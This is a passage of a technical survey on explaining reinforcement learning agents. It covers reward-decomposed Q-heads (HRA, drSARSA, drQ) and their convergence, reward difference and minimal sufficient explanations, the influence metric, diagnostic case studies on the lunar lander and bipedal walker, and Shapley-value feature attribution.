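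An attractor can occur without a tie or an explicit "wait" action. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent against a wall with three fruits around it, where every step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. If γ is above 0.5, the HRA rule makes the agent push against the wall indefinitely. Random tie-breaking wouldn't help, because pushing against the wall has strictly the highest total Q-value.

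"Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning" proves that attractors, states where the agent stays put because its channels favor different actions, cannot occur if no action is ever worse for any channel than losing a turn. This condition may hold for scheduling jobs but fails for most navigation. The paper also proves that a low discount factor rules out attractors when moves are predictable and reversible and rewards are never negative. With four actions, γ has to be at most one third, which makes a reward five steps away almost worthless.

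Their experiments used Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game with up to 75 fruits and two randomly moving ghosts. With γ at 0.9, the HRA agent walked to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, it played almost optimally. An agent that used the next action best for the sum, as drQ does, was also near-optimal with γ at 0.9. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, this agent still outperformed the HRA agents, even when its noise had 100 times the variance of theirs.

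The same paper contains good evidence that HRA speeds up learning, which was its original purpose. On a small fruit grid, the researchers trained networks on the exact values for 1,000 states. The networks learned HRA's totals more easily than the true optimal values, and learned faster still when they predicted the parts separately. Performance fell sharply as γ approached 1 and attractors appeared. HRA is a reasonable choice for someone who wants fast learning and can check the resulting behaviour, but its heads are a poor source of explanations.

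### Learning from the exploring policy

The idea behind drSARSA comes from Q-decomposition, a design by Russell and Zimdars in which each of several subagents learns its own Q-values and sends them to a central arbitrator. The arbitrator takes the action with the highest total Q-value across subagents.

Subagents should report the values of all actions to the arbitrator rather than recommend a single action. Suppose one subagent of a racing car values left at 10, right at 0 and straight on at 8, while another values them at 0, 10 and 8. If each reported only its highest-valued action, one would recommend left and the other right. An arbitrator that receives all the values can add them and choose straight on, which totals 16, while left and right total 10 each.

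Russell and Zimdars found that the whole system reaches a globally optimal policy if each subagent uses SARSA, but not if each uses ordinary Q-learning. A fishery problem shows why. In it, a commissioner decides each season what share of the local fish each fisherman may catch, and the stocks collapse if every fisherman follows a selfish strategy. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reuses their reward for this problem. A subagent using ordinary Q-learning values today's quota as if all future quotas will suit its own fisherman, while one using SARSA learns from the quotas the commissioner actually sets.

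Erwig and colleagues applied this rule to explanation by treating each subagent as a type of reward. Their fruit-collecting agent had eight heads for fruit locations and one for lightning. They noted that the heads generally learn values for the exploring policy. The lightning head's values, for example, include strikes that happen because the agent, exploring at random, entered a dangerous area that the finished agent would avoid.

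Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the result of drSARSA more cautiously than Russell and Zimdars do. In their account, it converges to an ε-optimal policy, roughly the best policy for an agent that keeps making random moves at rate ε, and each head converges to the right value for this policy. The two accounts agree if ε decays to zero slowly enough. In practice, training usually ends with ε still above zero.

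Reducing exploration would shrink the error but give the agent less experience of the actions it rejects. If the agent in the gold example explored 3 percent of the time instead of 30, the misplaced treasure value would fall from 0.9 to about 0.08, but the agent would try waiting and treasure only once each in a hundred decisions. Juozapaitis and colleagues object to reducing exploration because explanations compare the chosen action with the rejected ones, so the agent needs accurate values for actions it seldom prefers. It can learn those values only by trying the actions. drQ avoids the conflict because its update uses the greedy next action however much the agent explores.

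### Why drQ converges

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ learns the correct channel Q-values when it stores them in a table. For every channel *c*, state *s* and action *a*, the learned value converges with probability 1:

$$Q_c^{t}(s,a) \;\longrightarrow\; Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

where *t* counts updates and π* is the optimal policy for the total reward. The conditions are the standard ones for Q-learning. The numbers of states and actions are finite, the agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates for each pair satisfy

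$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

The condition on the first sum ensures that the updates can correct an initial error of any size. The condition on the second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. Setting α to 1/*n* on the *n*th update satisfies both.

Convergence proofs for ordinary Q-learning rely on a contraction. If two tables of Q-values differ by at most some amount, then after the expected update is applied to both, they differ by at most γ times that amount. Repeated updates therefore make every starting table converge to the same values.

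The update for drQ's separate heads can enlarge a small difference between estimates. Suppose two versions of the gold example have the same estimates, except that treasure is worth 9.99 in one and 10.01 in the other. At 9.99, gold is the best next action, so the new estimate for waiting is (9, 0). At 10.01, treasure is best, and the new estimate is about (0, 9). The difference of 0.02 has grown to about 9 in each channel because a small change in the sum switched the next action for both heads. The totals for waiting still differ by only about 0.01.

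This stability of the total makes the proof possible. Adding up the drQ targets for all channels gives

$$\sum_c r_c + \gamma \sum_c Q_c(s',a') = r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a)$$

which is the ordinary Q-learning target. The usual proof therefore applies to the total, which converges to the optimal Q-value. Once the total is close enough, the best action in each state stops changing. From then on, every head is learning the value of a fixed policy, and that update is a contraction. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that such a mapping exists after a finite number of updates and that it leads to the correct channel Q-values.

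Before that point, a head's estimates can change a lot for reasons unrelated to its own channel. Suppose the agent in the gold example discovers the treasure first. Its estimate for waiting moves towards (0, 8.1). When it later finds the gold, this estimate moves to (9, 0), although the treasure is still there. An explanation from early in training can therefore describe plans that the agent is about to drop.

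Exact ties are harder because no single set of channel Q-values is correct until the agent settles on a prize. If gold and treasure were both worth 10, taking either would be optimal. The channel Q-values for waiting would then be (9, 0) under one optimal policy and (0, 9) under the other, both of which add up to 9.

Laroche and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that this rule, which they call empathic, makes the total converge to the optimum if every head sees the full state. The 2019 theorem adds the result for individual channels, which an explanation depends on. If each head sees only part of the state, it may lack the information to tell which action is best for the sum, and convergence is no longer guaranteed for the channels or the total. Laroche and colleagues never saw their agents fail to converge, but no convergence proof covered the Pac-Boy heads, which each saw one fruit.

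### From tables to shared layers

Large environments need a neural network, and Juozapaitis and colleagues extend drQ to one by adapting DQN. The agent stores its experiences in a memory and draws small random batches from it. For each experience *i* in a batch of *k*, it uses the reward and the next state to compute a target for every head, then adjusts the head's parameters, $\theta_c$, to reduce the squared error:

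$$L(\theta_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(y_{c,i} - Q_c(s_i,a_i;\theta_c)\right)^2$$

$$y_{c,i} = r_{c,i} + \gamma\, Q_c(s'_i, a_i^{+};\theta'_c), \qquad a_i^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s'_i,a';\theta'_c)$$

If the episode ends at $s'_i$, the target is $r_{c,i}$. The parameters $\theta'_c$ are an older copy that the agent refreshes periodically so that the targets don't shift at every step. The same loss works for the other two rules with a different $a_i^{+}$, which is each head's own best action for HRA and an action sampled from the exploring policy for drSARSA.

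The loss has to apply to each head separately. Suppose that for some action the progress head is 3 points too high and the fuel head is 3 points too low. The total is right, so a loss computed only on the total is zero for that action and corrects neither head. With one squared error per head, the loss is 9 + 9 = 18, and both heads change. The fruit experiment by van Seijen and colleagues shows the same distinction. Their DQN also had ten groups of outputs that fed into a sum, but it learned from the error in the sum, so nothing tied any group to a particular fruit.

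In that experiment, all ten heads shared a hidden layer of 250 units, fed by 110 inputs. With sharing, the network needs to learn useful features, such as the agent's position, only once, and every head's errors help train them. But sharing also lets channels interfere with each other. An error of 10 points in a crash head produces a gradient in the shared layers about a hundred times as large as an error of 0.1 in a fuel head does, so the network may learn channels with small rewards poorly.

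Q-heads don't have to share a network. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a robot arm to pick up objects by shape and colour, using a separate network for each property. The networks still depended on each other during training, because each update used the next action with the highest sum of Q-values across the networks.

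The convergence theorem does not apply to any of these networks because it assumes that the agent can change the estimate for one state without affecting the others. That is possible with a table, but not with a neural network whose weights are shared across states.

### The Cliffworld test

Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore checked the deep versions in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to calculate every channel's Q-value exactly. The channels were cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure. A cliff cost 10 points and a gold bar earned 10. One treasure was worth 1 point and another, lower on the map, was worth 15. Reaching a cliff, a monster or a treasure ended the episode. The best route led around and along a line of cliffs to the larger treasure.

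The researchers trained agents with each rule and averaged the results over five runs. At regular points in training, they calculated the exact channel Q-values of the agent's current greedy policy from the known rules of the grid, then measured the average absolute difference between these and the heads' learned values. This is the right comparison for an explanation because it shows whether the bars match what the agent will actually receive.

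The drQ and drSARSA agents both learned the optimal policy, and their errors fell almost to zero. HRA failed to learn the task, and its channel Q-values stayed far from the exact ones.

The separate heads showed what had gone wrong. In the cell directly below the larger treasure, the HRA agent moved right into a wall and stayed there until the episode ended. Its treasure head was close to correct, but its gold head gave extra value to every move except the one that reached the treasure, because after any other move an agent could still go back for the gold in the cliffs. The extra value was for gold that the HRA agent never went to get.

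A small phantom value is enough to cause the failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the 15-point treasure one step later lowers the treasure head's value by only about 0.15. Any expected gold worth more than that makes the agent prefer the wall to the treasure. The agent then faces the same choice on the next step, as in the gold example.

The Cliffworld results are strong evidence against using HRA's heads as explanations. In the same researchers' simulated lunar lander, HRA's policy got steadily worse, while drQ and drSARSA learned to land. Cliffworld is much weaker evidence for choosing between drQ and drSARSA, which did equally well there. By the end of training, only 10 percent of decisions were random, so each of the four moves was chosen at random just 2.5 percent of the time, and the bias was small. The networks were also linear, with a separate input for each position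 and no shared layers, which made them close to tables. The test confirms the theory in this simple setting, where it should hold, but does not show how accurate the heads are in a large network.

Methods with the same name can train their heads by different rules. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the name HRA for a robot controller with one head for completing the task and one for grasping. Both heads learn from the next action that the robot's policies choose (an actor-critic design), so they avoid the mismatch that creates attractors. Success rose from 60 to 90 percent at picking up and placing a banana, over 20 trials, and from 25 to 95 percent at moving blocks in simulation. The new system also changed how the arm and gripper learned together, so the heads alone may not account for the gain.

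Septon and colleagues used HRA to train the highway agent and showed people its channel Q-values as explanations. They checked that it learned about as well as an agent without separate heads. This check rules out a failure as obvious as the one in Cliffworld, but not an error like the one in the gold example with γ at 0.5, where the agent acted correctly but half of its explanation was wrong. Under HRA's original rule, the bar for keeping right would show the predicted reward for keeping right if the car maximized only that reward from the next step on.

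## Explaining a preference from the heads

Once the Q-heads have learned their channels, explaining why an agent prefers one action to another takes only subtraction. A reward difference explanation (RDX) lists how much better or worse the preferred action is in each channel. A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens that list to a few advantages that justify the choice, plus the disadvantages that make each of those advantages necessary. Erwig and colleagues introduced the RDX and a first version of the MSX with only the advantages. Juozapaitis and colleagues added the disadvantages a year later.

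### Subtracting one action from another

For two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state *s*, the RDX has one entry per channel:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry is a reason to prefer $a_1$, and a negative entry is a reason to prefer $a_2$. The entries add up to the overall preference, $Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$, which makes the RDX a sound explanation.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a crowded square. It can drive around the square at full speed (action 1) or cut slowly through the crowd (action 2). Its reward has five channels: payment for the parcel, the customer's rating, collisions, battery use and noise.

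| Channel | Action 1: around | Action 2: through | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Rating | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Collision | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Battery | −8 | −2 | −6 |
| Noise | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | −1 | +3.5 |

The robot drives around the square because that action's Q-value is 3.5 points higher. The last column is the RDX. Collisions favour driving around, even though both collision values are negative, because that route has the smaller expected penalty.

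Anyone can check an RDX by adding up its entries and comparing the sum with the difference in total Q-value. Lu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the channel Q-values for three points where their robot arm could pick up an object, so that users could ask about the arm's choice. The chosen point, on a blue cube, scored 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape. Another point, also on a blue cube, scored 0.577 and 0.426. The chosen point is 0.02 worse on colour, 0.09 better on shape and 0.07 better overall. But the prompt they printed gives the shape difference as −0.09. The wrong sign makes the chosen point look worse in both channels, and the check would have caught it.

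### The smallest sufficient set

An RDX with ten or twenty entries is hard to take in, and many of the entries may be tiny. To find the MSX, first add up the sizes of all the disadvantages:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

For the delivery robot, *d* is 6 + 0.5 = 6.5. The positive part of the MSX is the smallest set of channels whose advantages add up to more than *d*:

$$\text{MSX}^{+} = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

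where *C* is the set of all channels and |*M*| is the number of channels in *M*. A simple greedy procedure finds this set by adding advantages from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds *d*. The robot's parcel advantage of 5 is not enough. Adding the rating advantage of 3 gives 8, which is more than 6.5, so the positive set is parcel and rating. The procedure works because no other *k* channels can have a larger sum than the *k* largest advantages. If those fall short, every set of that size does.

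Parcel and collision would also have been enough, since 5 + 2 = 7. When several sets of the same size qualify, Juozapaitis and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum. Here that is the set with the rating channel, whose sum is one point higher.

The negative part of the MSX shows why the positive set can't be smaller. It starts from the just-insufficient advantage, which is what remains of the positive set after removing its smallest member:

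$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^{+}} \Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^{+}} \Delta_c$$

$$\text{MSX}^{-} = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

For the robot, *v* is 8 − 3 = 5. The battery disadvantage of 6 exceeds this, so the negative set contains only battery. The robot drives around the square because the better payment and rating together outweigh all the disadvantages of that route. Payment alone, at 5 points, would not outweigh the battery disadvantage, and neither would rating alone, at 3, so both advantages are needed.

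An MSX is a short proof that one action scores higher than another, and some of the channels needed for that proof may not be decisive. If the designer deleted the rating channel, the remaining differences would total 0.5 and the robot would still prefer to drive around, because the collision advantage would make up the shortfall. Deleting the parcel channel would change the total to −1.5 and reverse the preference.

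How much shorter an MSX is than an RDX depends on the case. If every advantage is needed to outweigh the disadvantages, the positive set contains all of them. If the preferred action is better in every channel, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, since there are no disadvantages to outweigh.

Erwig and colleagues measured how many channels an explanation needs for their fruit-collecting agent, which has nine. In one position, moving right had disadvantages of 0.20 compared with moving up, but three pieces of fruit together worth 0.22 outweighed them. Compared with moving left, one fruit worth 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. A single channel was enough for the vast majority of action pairs. The test used one small grid with a separate channel for each fruit, so it is weak evidence about other tasks. The margins in both examples are only about 0.02, and an error slightly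 larger than that in one head could invalidate either proof.

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) had set a stricter standard in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*. Their explanations must include enough terms to prove that the recommended action beats every alternative, even if each omitted term takes its worst possible reward. They tried this on a program that recommends university courses, where an explanation could have up to four terms. One term was enough in 134 of 182 cases, and two in the rest. In a program that helps people with dementia wash their hands, where an explanation could have up to 19 terms, every explanation needed at least two. Most needed two to four, and 25 of the 382 needed six.

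The pairwise MSX is usually shorter because an action may beat different alternatives for different reasons, and the stricter explanation has to include all of them. But a user who wants to know why the robot rejected four other routes needs four separate MSXs. Erwig and colleagues object that the older method in effect gives every state its own reward component, which limits it to small problems. The objection is only partly fair, because Khan and colleagues describe another version that needs just one term for each value of each reward variable. Both versions require a known model of the environment, whereas Q-heads can learn from experience alone.

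Later researchers have mostly combined these explanations with other methods. Saulières lists six works that do so, using the channel Q-values either directly or through an RDX or MSX. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies both to agents that adjust how a network encodes data for virtual and augmented reality.

### Why a large bar may not matter

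The choice depends only on differences between actions, so the tallest bar in a chart of channel Q-values may not explain it. Suppose the delivery robot also earns 40 points for staying on duty, whichever route it takes. The duty bar would be the tallest for both actions, but its entry in the RDX would be zero, and the robot would make the same choice without it.

Lu and colleagues offer a simple explanation that can mislead in this way. It identifies the channel with the highest Q-value for the chosen action as the one that contributed most. For the chosen point, on a blue cube, this is colour, at 0.557 against 0.516 for shape. But the other point on a blue cube scored even higher on colour, so colour can't be why the arm preferred the chosen point to that one. A third point, on a red cube, scored 0.745 for shape but only 0.017 for colour, so colour was the whole reason the arm preferred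 the chosen point to this one. The RDX gives the right answer in both cases because it always compares the chosen action with a particular alternative.

When actions are continuous, there may be no obvious alternative. A robot that can set its speed to any value rejects infinitely many speeds at once, and comparing its choice with a speed that is almost the same gives differences close to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed the influence metric, which measures how much the action would change if a channel were absent. In its ideal form, the influence of channel *c* in state *s* is

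$$I_c^{*}(s) = \left\lVert \pi^{*}(s) - \pi^{*}_{\neg c}(s) \right\rVert_2$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy for the full reward, $\pi^{*}_{\neg c}$ is the best policy without channel *c*, and the double bars stand for the ordinary distance between two actions. Calculating this exactly would mean training another agent for every channel, so MacGlashan and colleagues make two approximations.

The first keeps the current channel Q-values and looks for the best action with and without channel *c*:

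$$\left\lVert \arg\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \arg\max_a Q^{\pi}_{\neg c}(s,a) \right\rVert_2$$

where $Q^{\pi}_{\neg c}$ is the weighted sum of the other channels' Q-values. This ignores the fact that an agent without the channel would also act differently later on. The second approximation avoids the search for the best action, which is slow and sensitive to noise. It asks only which way a small step from the agent's current action, $\bar{a}$, would improve the Q-value:

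$$I_c^{\pi}(s) = \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{\bar{a}} Q^{\pi}(s,\bar{a}) - \nabla_{\bar{a}} Q^{\pi}_{\neg c}(s,\bar{a}) \right\rVert_2$$

Here λ is the step size and $\nabla_{\bar{a}}$ is the gradient, the direction and steepness of the Q-value's rise as the action changes. The two Q-values in this formula differ only by channel *c*, so the expression simplifies to

$$I_c^{\pi}(s) = \lambda\, |w_c| \left\lVert \nabla_{\bar{a}} Q_c^{\pi}(s,\bar{a}) \right\rVert_2$$

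A channel's influence is the steepness of its Q-value at the chosen action, multiplied by the channel's weight and the step size. Dividing each channel's influence by the total across channels gives its fractional influence, which makes channels easy to compare.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose any speed *x* from 0 to 5. Its channel Q-values are 40 for staying on duty, 4*x* for the parcel and −*x*² for the battery. The total, 40 + 4*x* − *x*², is highest at a speed of 2.

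| Channel | Value at speed 2 | Slope at speed 2 | Fractional influence | Best speed without the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 40 | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| Parcel | 8 | +4 | 50% | 0 |
| Battery | −4 | −4 | 50% | 5 |

The duty channel has by far the largest value but no influence. The last column shows what the second approximation loses. Removing the battery channel would change the speed by 3, and removing the parcel channel would change it by 2, but the metric gives them equal influence because their slopes at speed 2 are equally steep. The metric can also miss a penalty that is flat near the chosen action. If the collision penalty applies only above a speed of 3, the collision channel has zero influence at speed 2, even if the robot would drive much faster without that channel.

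MacGlashan and colleagues recommend influence rather than the RDX for continuous actions. They also prefer influence because it is easier to average over many states. With a fixed list of actions there is no gradient to take, so they suggest measuring how far the action probabilities would shift, but they did not develop that version.

Some agents with separate value outputs support neither kind of explanation. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a camera-based driving system that learns from a teacher agent. The teacher's critic, a network that predicts future reward, has eight channels. It rates situations instead of individual actions, so there are no pairs of bars to subtract and no slopes to measure. The teacher also improves its policy from the returns it collects in simulation. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that in such agents, the channel predictions have a weaker link to the decisions.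 The eight channels can help researchers diagnose training problems, but they don't directly explain why the teacher braked.

### What the bars revealed

The best evidence that these tools are useful is the faults and surprises that researchers have used them to find. Most involve the simulated lunar lander, whose reward includes shaping rewards, which are terms meant to guide learning.

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared firing the main engine with doing nothing when the lander was close to the pad. The MSX consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad, not the crash penalty, which they had expected to matter most. The same shaping rewards generally made up most of the MSX at other decision points too, for both the drQ and the drSARSA agent. MacGlashan and colleagues later found a similar pattern using a different learning algorithm, continuous engine controls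 and the influence metric. Averaged over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout training. The crash penalty's influence started high and then declined, while the landing reward had little influence in the earliest part of training. Several other channels never had much influence, which suggests that the designer could drop them or needs to re-examine them.

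Two research groups agree on this, which makes it a solid finding about the lander, but the crash penalty may still have been important. A competent lander that skips one engine burst can correct its descent at the next step. It will probably land safely either way, so the crash channel's value hardly differs between the two actions. A small entry in an RDX means choosing one action over the other makes little difference to that channel, even if the channel had a large effect on the policy as a whole.

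The bars also explained why the HRA agent crashed. Just before one crash, it preferred doing nothing to firing its main engine. The RDX showed that doing nothing avoided expected penalties for fuel, high speed and tilting. Crashing ended the episode and stopped these penalties. Although HRA's heads forecast poorly, the differences in their values between actions still show how the agent made the wrong choice.

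#### Penalty heads with positive values

In the same HRA agent, some heads for channels that could only subtract points, such as the speed penalty, also predicted large positive values. No policy can earn a positive total from penalties alone, so these predictions had to be wrong. The error would be hard to notice without separate heads, because an ordinary Q-value can correctly be positive or negative.

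Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the fault to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each parameter's updates. Early in training, Adam's updates could push a penalty head's estimate slightly above zero. The agent then used this estimate in the targets for other states, and the error grew as it spread.

MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version in their own lander. After the agent had learned to land, its crash predictions drifted back and forth across zero. They corrected this by capping the training target at zero,

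$$y_{\text{crash}} = \min\left(0,\; r_{\text{crash}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\right)$$

and by adding a training penalty whenever the head's own prediction was positive. The predictions then stayed negative, but the agent learned to land no better than before. The problem was most pronounced when they cut the agent's memory of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, and their published comparison uses this smaller memory. They also trained with Adam but did not test whether it was the cause, so the link to the optimizer rests on the earlier study.

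#### A landing head that went flat

MacGlashan and colleagues also checked each head's predictions against the rewards the lander later collected. Most matched well, but after touchdown the landing head's prediction stayed flat while the true value kept rising as the reward came closer.

The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the lander's inputs don't change during that time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 points is worth about 82 when it is 20 steps away and 99 when it is one step away. A network that receives the same input in both cases must output the same value, so it can't be correct in both.

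The researchers added an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving. They trained two new prediction models on 2,000 recorded flights, one with the extra input and one without, and tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. With the input, the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05 points, and the correlation between predicted and actual values rose from 0.52 to nearly 1. This is convincing evidence that missing information caused the flat line. The test shows an improvement only in prediction, since the agent could already land without the extra input.

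#### A walker that stood still

The last case involves a simulated two-legged robot, the Bipedal Walker, on a course with obstacles and pits. It earns points for moving forward and loses points for falling. An untrained walker is much more likely to fall than to make progress, so it learns about the penalty first. Early in training, the falling channel had more influence than the forward channel, and the forward head predicted values close to zero. The walker had learned to avoid falling by standing still, which gave it little chance to discover that walking earns points.

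MacGlashan and colleagues responded by raising the weight on the falling channel during training, from 0.01 at the start to nearly its normal value of 1 after a million steps. Over ten runs, walkers trained this way made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 steps than walkers with a constant weight. The forward channel had the larger influence from early on, as the diagnosis predicted. The walker eventually learned a good policy without the schedule too, so the benefit was faster learning.

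Influence also helped explain single moments in a trained walker's run. The forward channel had the most influence for most of one run, but the falling channel had more when the walker was about to drop into a pit, and again when an obstacle blocked its way and it stood in place. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the walker preferred standing to falling once it could no longer advance, and that it might need more exploration to learn to get past the obstacle.

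### Checking what the heads predict

The positive penalty values and the flat landing prediction were both errors in the heads, yet an RDX built from them would still have summed exactly to the difference in Q-values. The heads show what an agent expects, which may be false. MacGlashan and colleagues likewise call value estimates an agent's beliefs and warn that treating them as facts could mislead people.

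Lu and colleagues likewise write that the reliability of their explanations depends heavily on how well the agent has learned. Their robot arm chose correctly in about 91 percent of its grasps, compared with 88 percent for an agent without separate heads, and they took this as a reason to trust the explanations to some extent. But good performance is weak evidence that the explanations are reliable, as the gold example with HRA showed.

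Comparing predictions with collected rewards, as MacGlashan and colleagues did, is a better test, but it covers only half of an RDX. If the delivery robot drives around the square, an engineer can confirm from its records that the battery penalty was about 8 points, but not that the penalty for cutting through the crowd would have been only 2, because the robot never took that route. If the true figure were 7, the battery disadvantage would be 1 point instead of 6, and the parcel advantage alone would justify the choice. In a simulator, the engineer can return the robot to the same state, make it take the rejected route once, let it follow its usual policy from there, and record what each channel earns. Repeating both routes many times and averaging the results would test every entry in the RDX.

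## Shapley values for the features behind a Q-value

An RDX shows which rewards favour an action, but not which inputs led the network to predict those rewards. Shapley values show this by dividing a Q-value among the features of the state. The method works on any trained network, but the result depends on an assumption about what the network would output without some of the features.

### Dividing a joint result

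Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. It starts from a characteristic function, *v*, which gives the result that each possible group of players, or coalition, would achieve without the others. If the players join one at a time, each player's marginal contribution is the change in *v* when that player joins. The Shapley value of player *i* is the average of this contribution over all orders of joining:

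$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right]$$

where *F* is the set of all *n* players. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *C* join before *i*.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. A vote needs a majority of the 100 seats, so any two parties can pass it and no party can pass it alone. The parties can join a coalition in six different orders, and in each one the second party to join turns a failed vote into a successful one. Each party is second in two of these orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with 2 seats.

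The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The players' values add up to *v*(*F*) − *v*(∅), the result with everyone minus the result with no one |
| Linearity | If a game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of their values in the two games |
| Symmetry | Two players who make equal contributions to every coalition receive equal values |
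| Nullity | A player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero |

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies those three but still gives a share to a player who contributes nothing.

### What it means to hide a feature

To apply this to a Q-network, an engineer picks one state *s* and one action *a*. The players are the features of the state, although reward channels could be players too. When every feature is known, the result of the game is the network's output, *Q*(*s*, *a*). The engineer also needs a result for every smaller coalition, such as the one where only the car's speed is known. The network can't run with missing inputs, so the engineer fills them in with values from other states, runs the network on each version and averages the outputs.

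There are two common ways to fill in the missing values:

$$v_{\text{off}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[Q\big((s_C, s'_{\bar{C}}), a\big)\right] \qquad v_{\text{on}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[Q(s',a) \mid s'_C = s_C\right]$$

Here $s_C$ contains the known features, $\bar{C}$ is the set of hidden ones, and *s′* is a state drawn according to how often the agent visits it. The data manifold is the set of inputs that can realistically occur. Off-manifold sampling, on the left, keeps the known features and takes the hidden ones from a random state, as if the features were independent, so it often produces inputs outside the manifold. On-manifold sampling, on the right, uses only states that match the known features.

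With either method, the value of the empty coalition is the action's average Q-value over the states the agent visits. This average is the baseline. By the efficiency property, the features' Shapley values add up to the Q-value minus the baseline, whereas channel Q-values add up to the Q-value itself.

In an example by Beechey and colleagues, a car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car loses 1 point per turn and earns 10 for arriving, with no discounting, so the turn it takes is worth 8 points at the first junction and 9 at the second. Each is a state value, the expected reward if the agent follows its policy from that state on. The baseline is their average, 8.5.

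With on-manifold sampling, either feature alone identifies the first junction and lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. The two features share this drop equally, so each receives −0.25. Off-manifold sampling also runs the network on two signs the car never meets, one pointing right at 2 miles and one pointing left at 10 miles. If the network ignores direction and outputs 8 for 10 miles and 9 for 2 miles, distance receives −0.5 and direction receives 0.

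Suppose a second network gives the same outputs except for the impossible sign pointing right at 2 miles, where it outputs 20. The two networks give identical outputs for every sign the car will encounter, but the off-manifold Shapley values change to +2.75 for direction and −3.25 for distance. The on-manifold values remain −0.25 for both features.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often this kind of problem leads to wrong explanations. They generated sets of 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99 percent of the points, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, 0 or 1. In the other 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A model detected the outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the five largest Shapley values.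 The off-manifold method, which created outliers of its own by combining features from different points, failed this test in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. On-manifold explanations failed far less often.

Their second experiment shows that off-manifold values can hide a bias. They trained a network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the input for sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people, but the off-manifold value for sex fell to zero. Other inputs that correlate with sex could supply the same information. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

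On-manifold sampling has the opposite drawback, because it can credit a feature that the network ignores. The first road-sign network never used direction, yet direction received −0.25 because it reveals the distance. This would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether a broken direction sensor could change the output. A broken sensor can produce unrealistic inputs, so off-manifold sampling is closer to the right test for that question, even though Frye and colleagues make a strong case against evaluating networks on such inputs.

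On-manifold sampling is also harder. In *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) compute Shapley values during training and use them to guide learning. They note that on-manifold sampling requires conditional distributions, which are hard to model with many features and take a lot of computation to estimate as the agent learns. The terms are easy to confuse. The paper's text wrongly pairs conditional averages with off-manifold sampling, but its formulas correctly pair them with on-manifold sampling.

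### A low value where the best action never changes

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* works through an example on a grid two columns wide and three rows high. The two top squares are goals. Every move subtracts 1 point, reaching a goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. States 1 and 2 are the bottom squares, and states 3 and 4 are the middle ones. North is the best action in all four, with Q-values of 8, 8, 9 and 9.

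The features are the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates. For the Q-value of North in state 1, on-manifold sampling gives these results:

| Known features | States that match | Average Q-value for North |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| Horizontal only | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| Vertical only | 1, 2 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 |

The vertical coordinate lowers the average by 0.5 whether it joins first or second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The horizontal coordinate doesn't change the average, so its value is 0.

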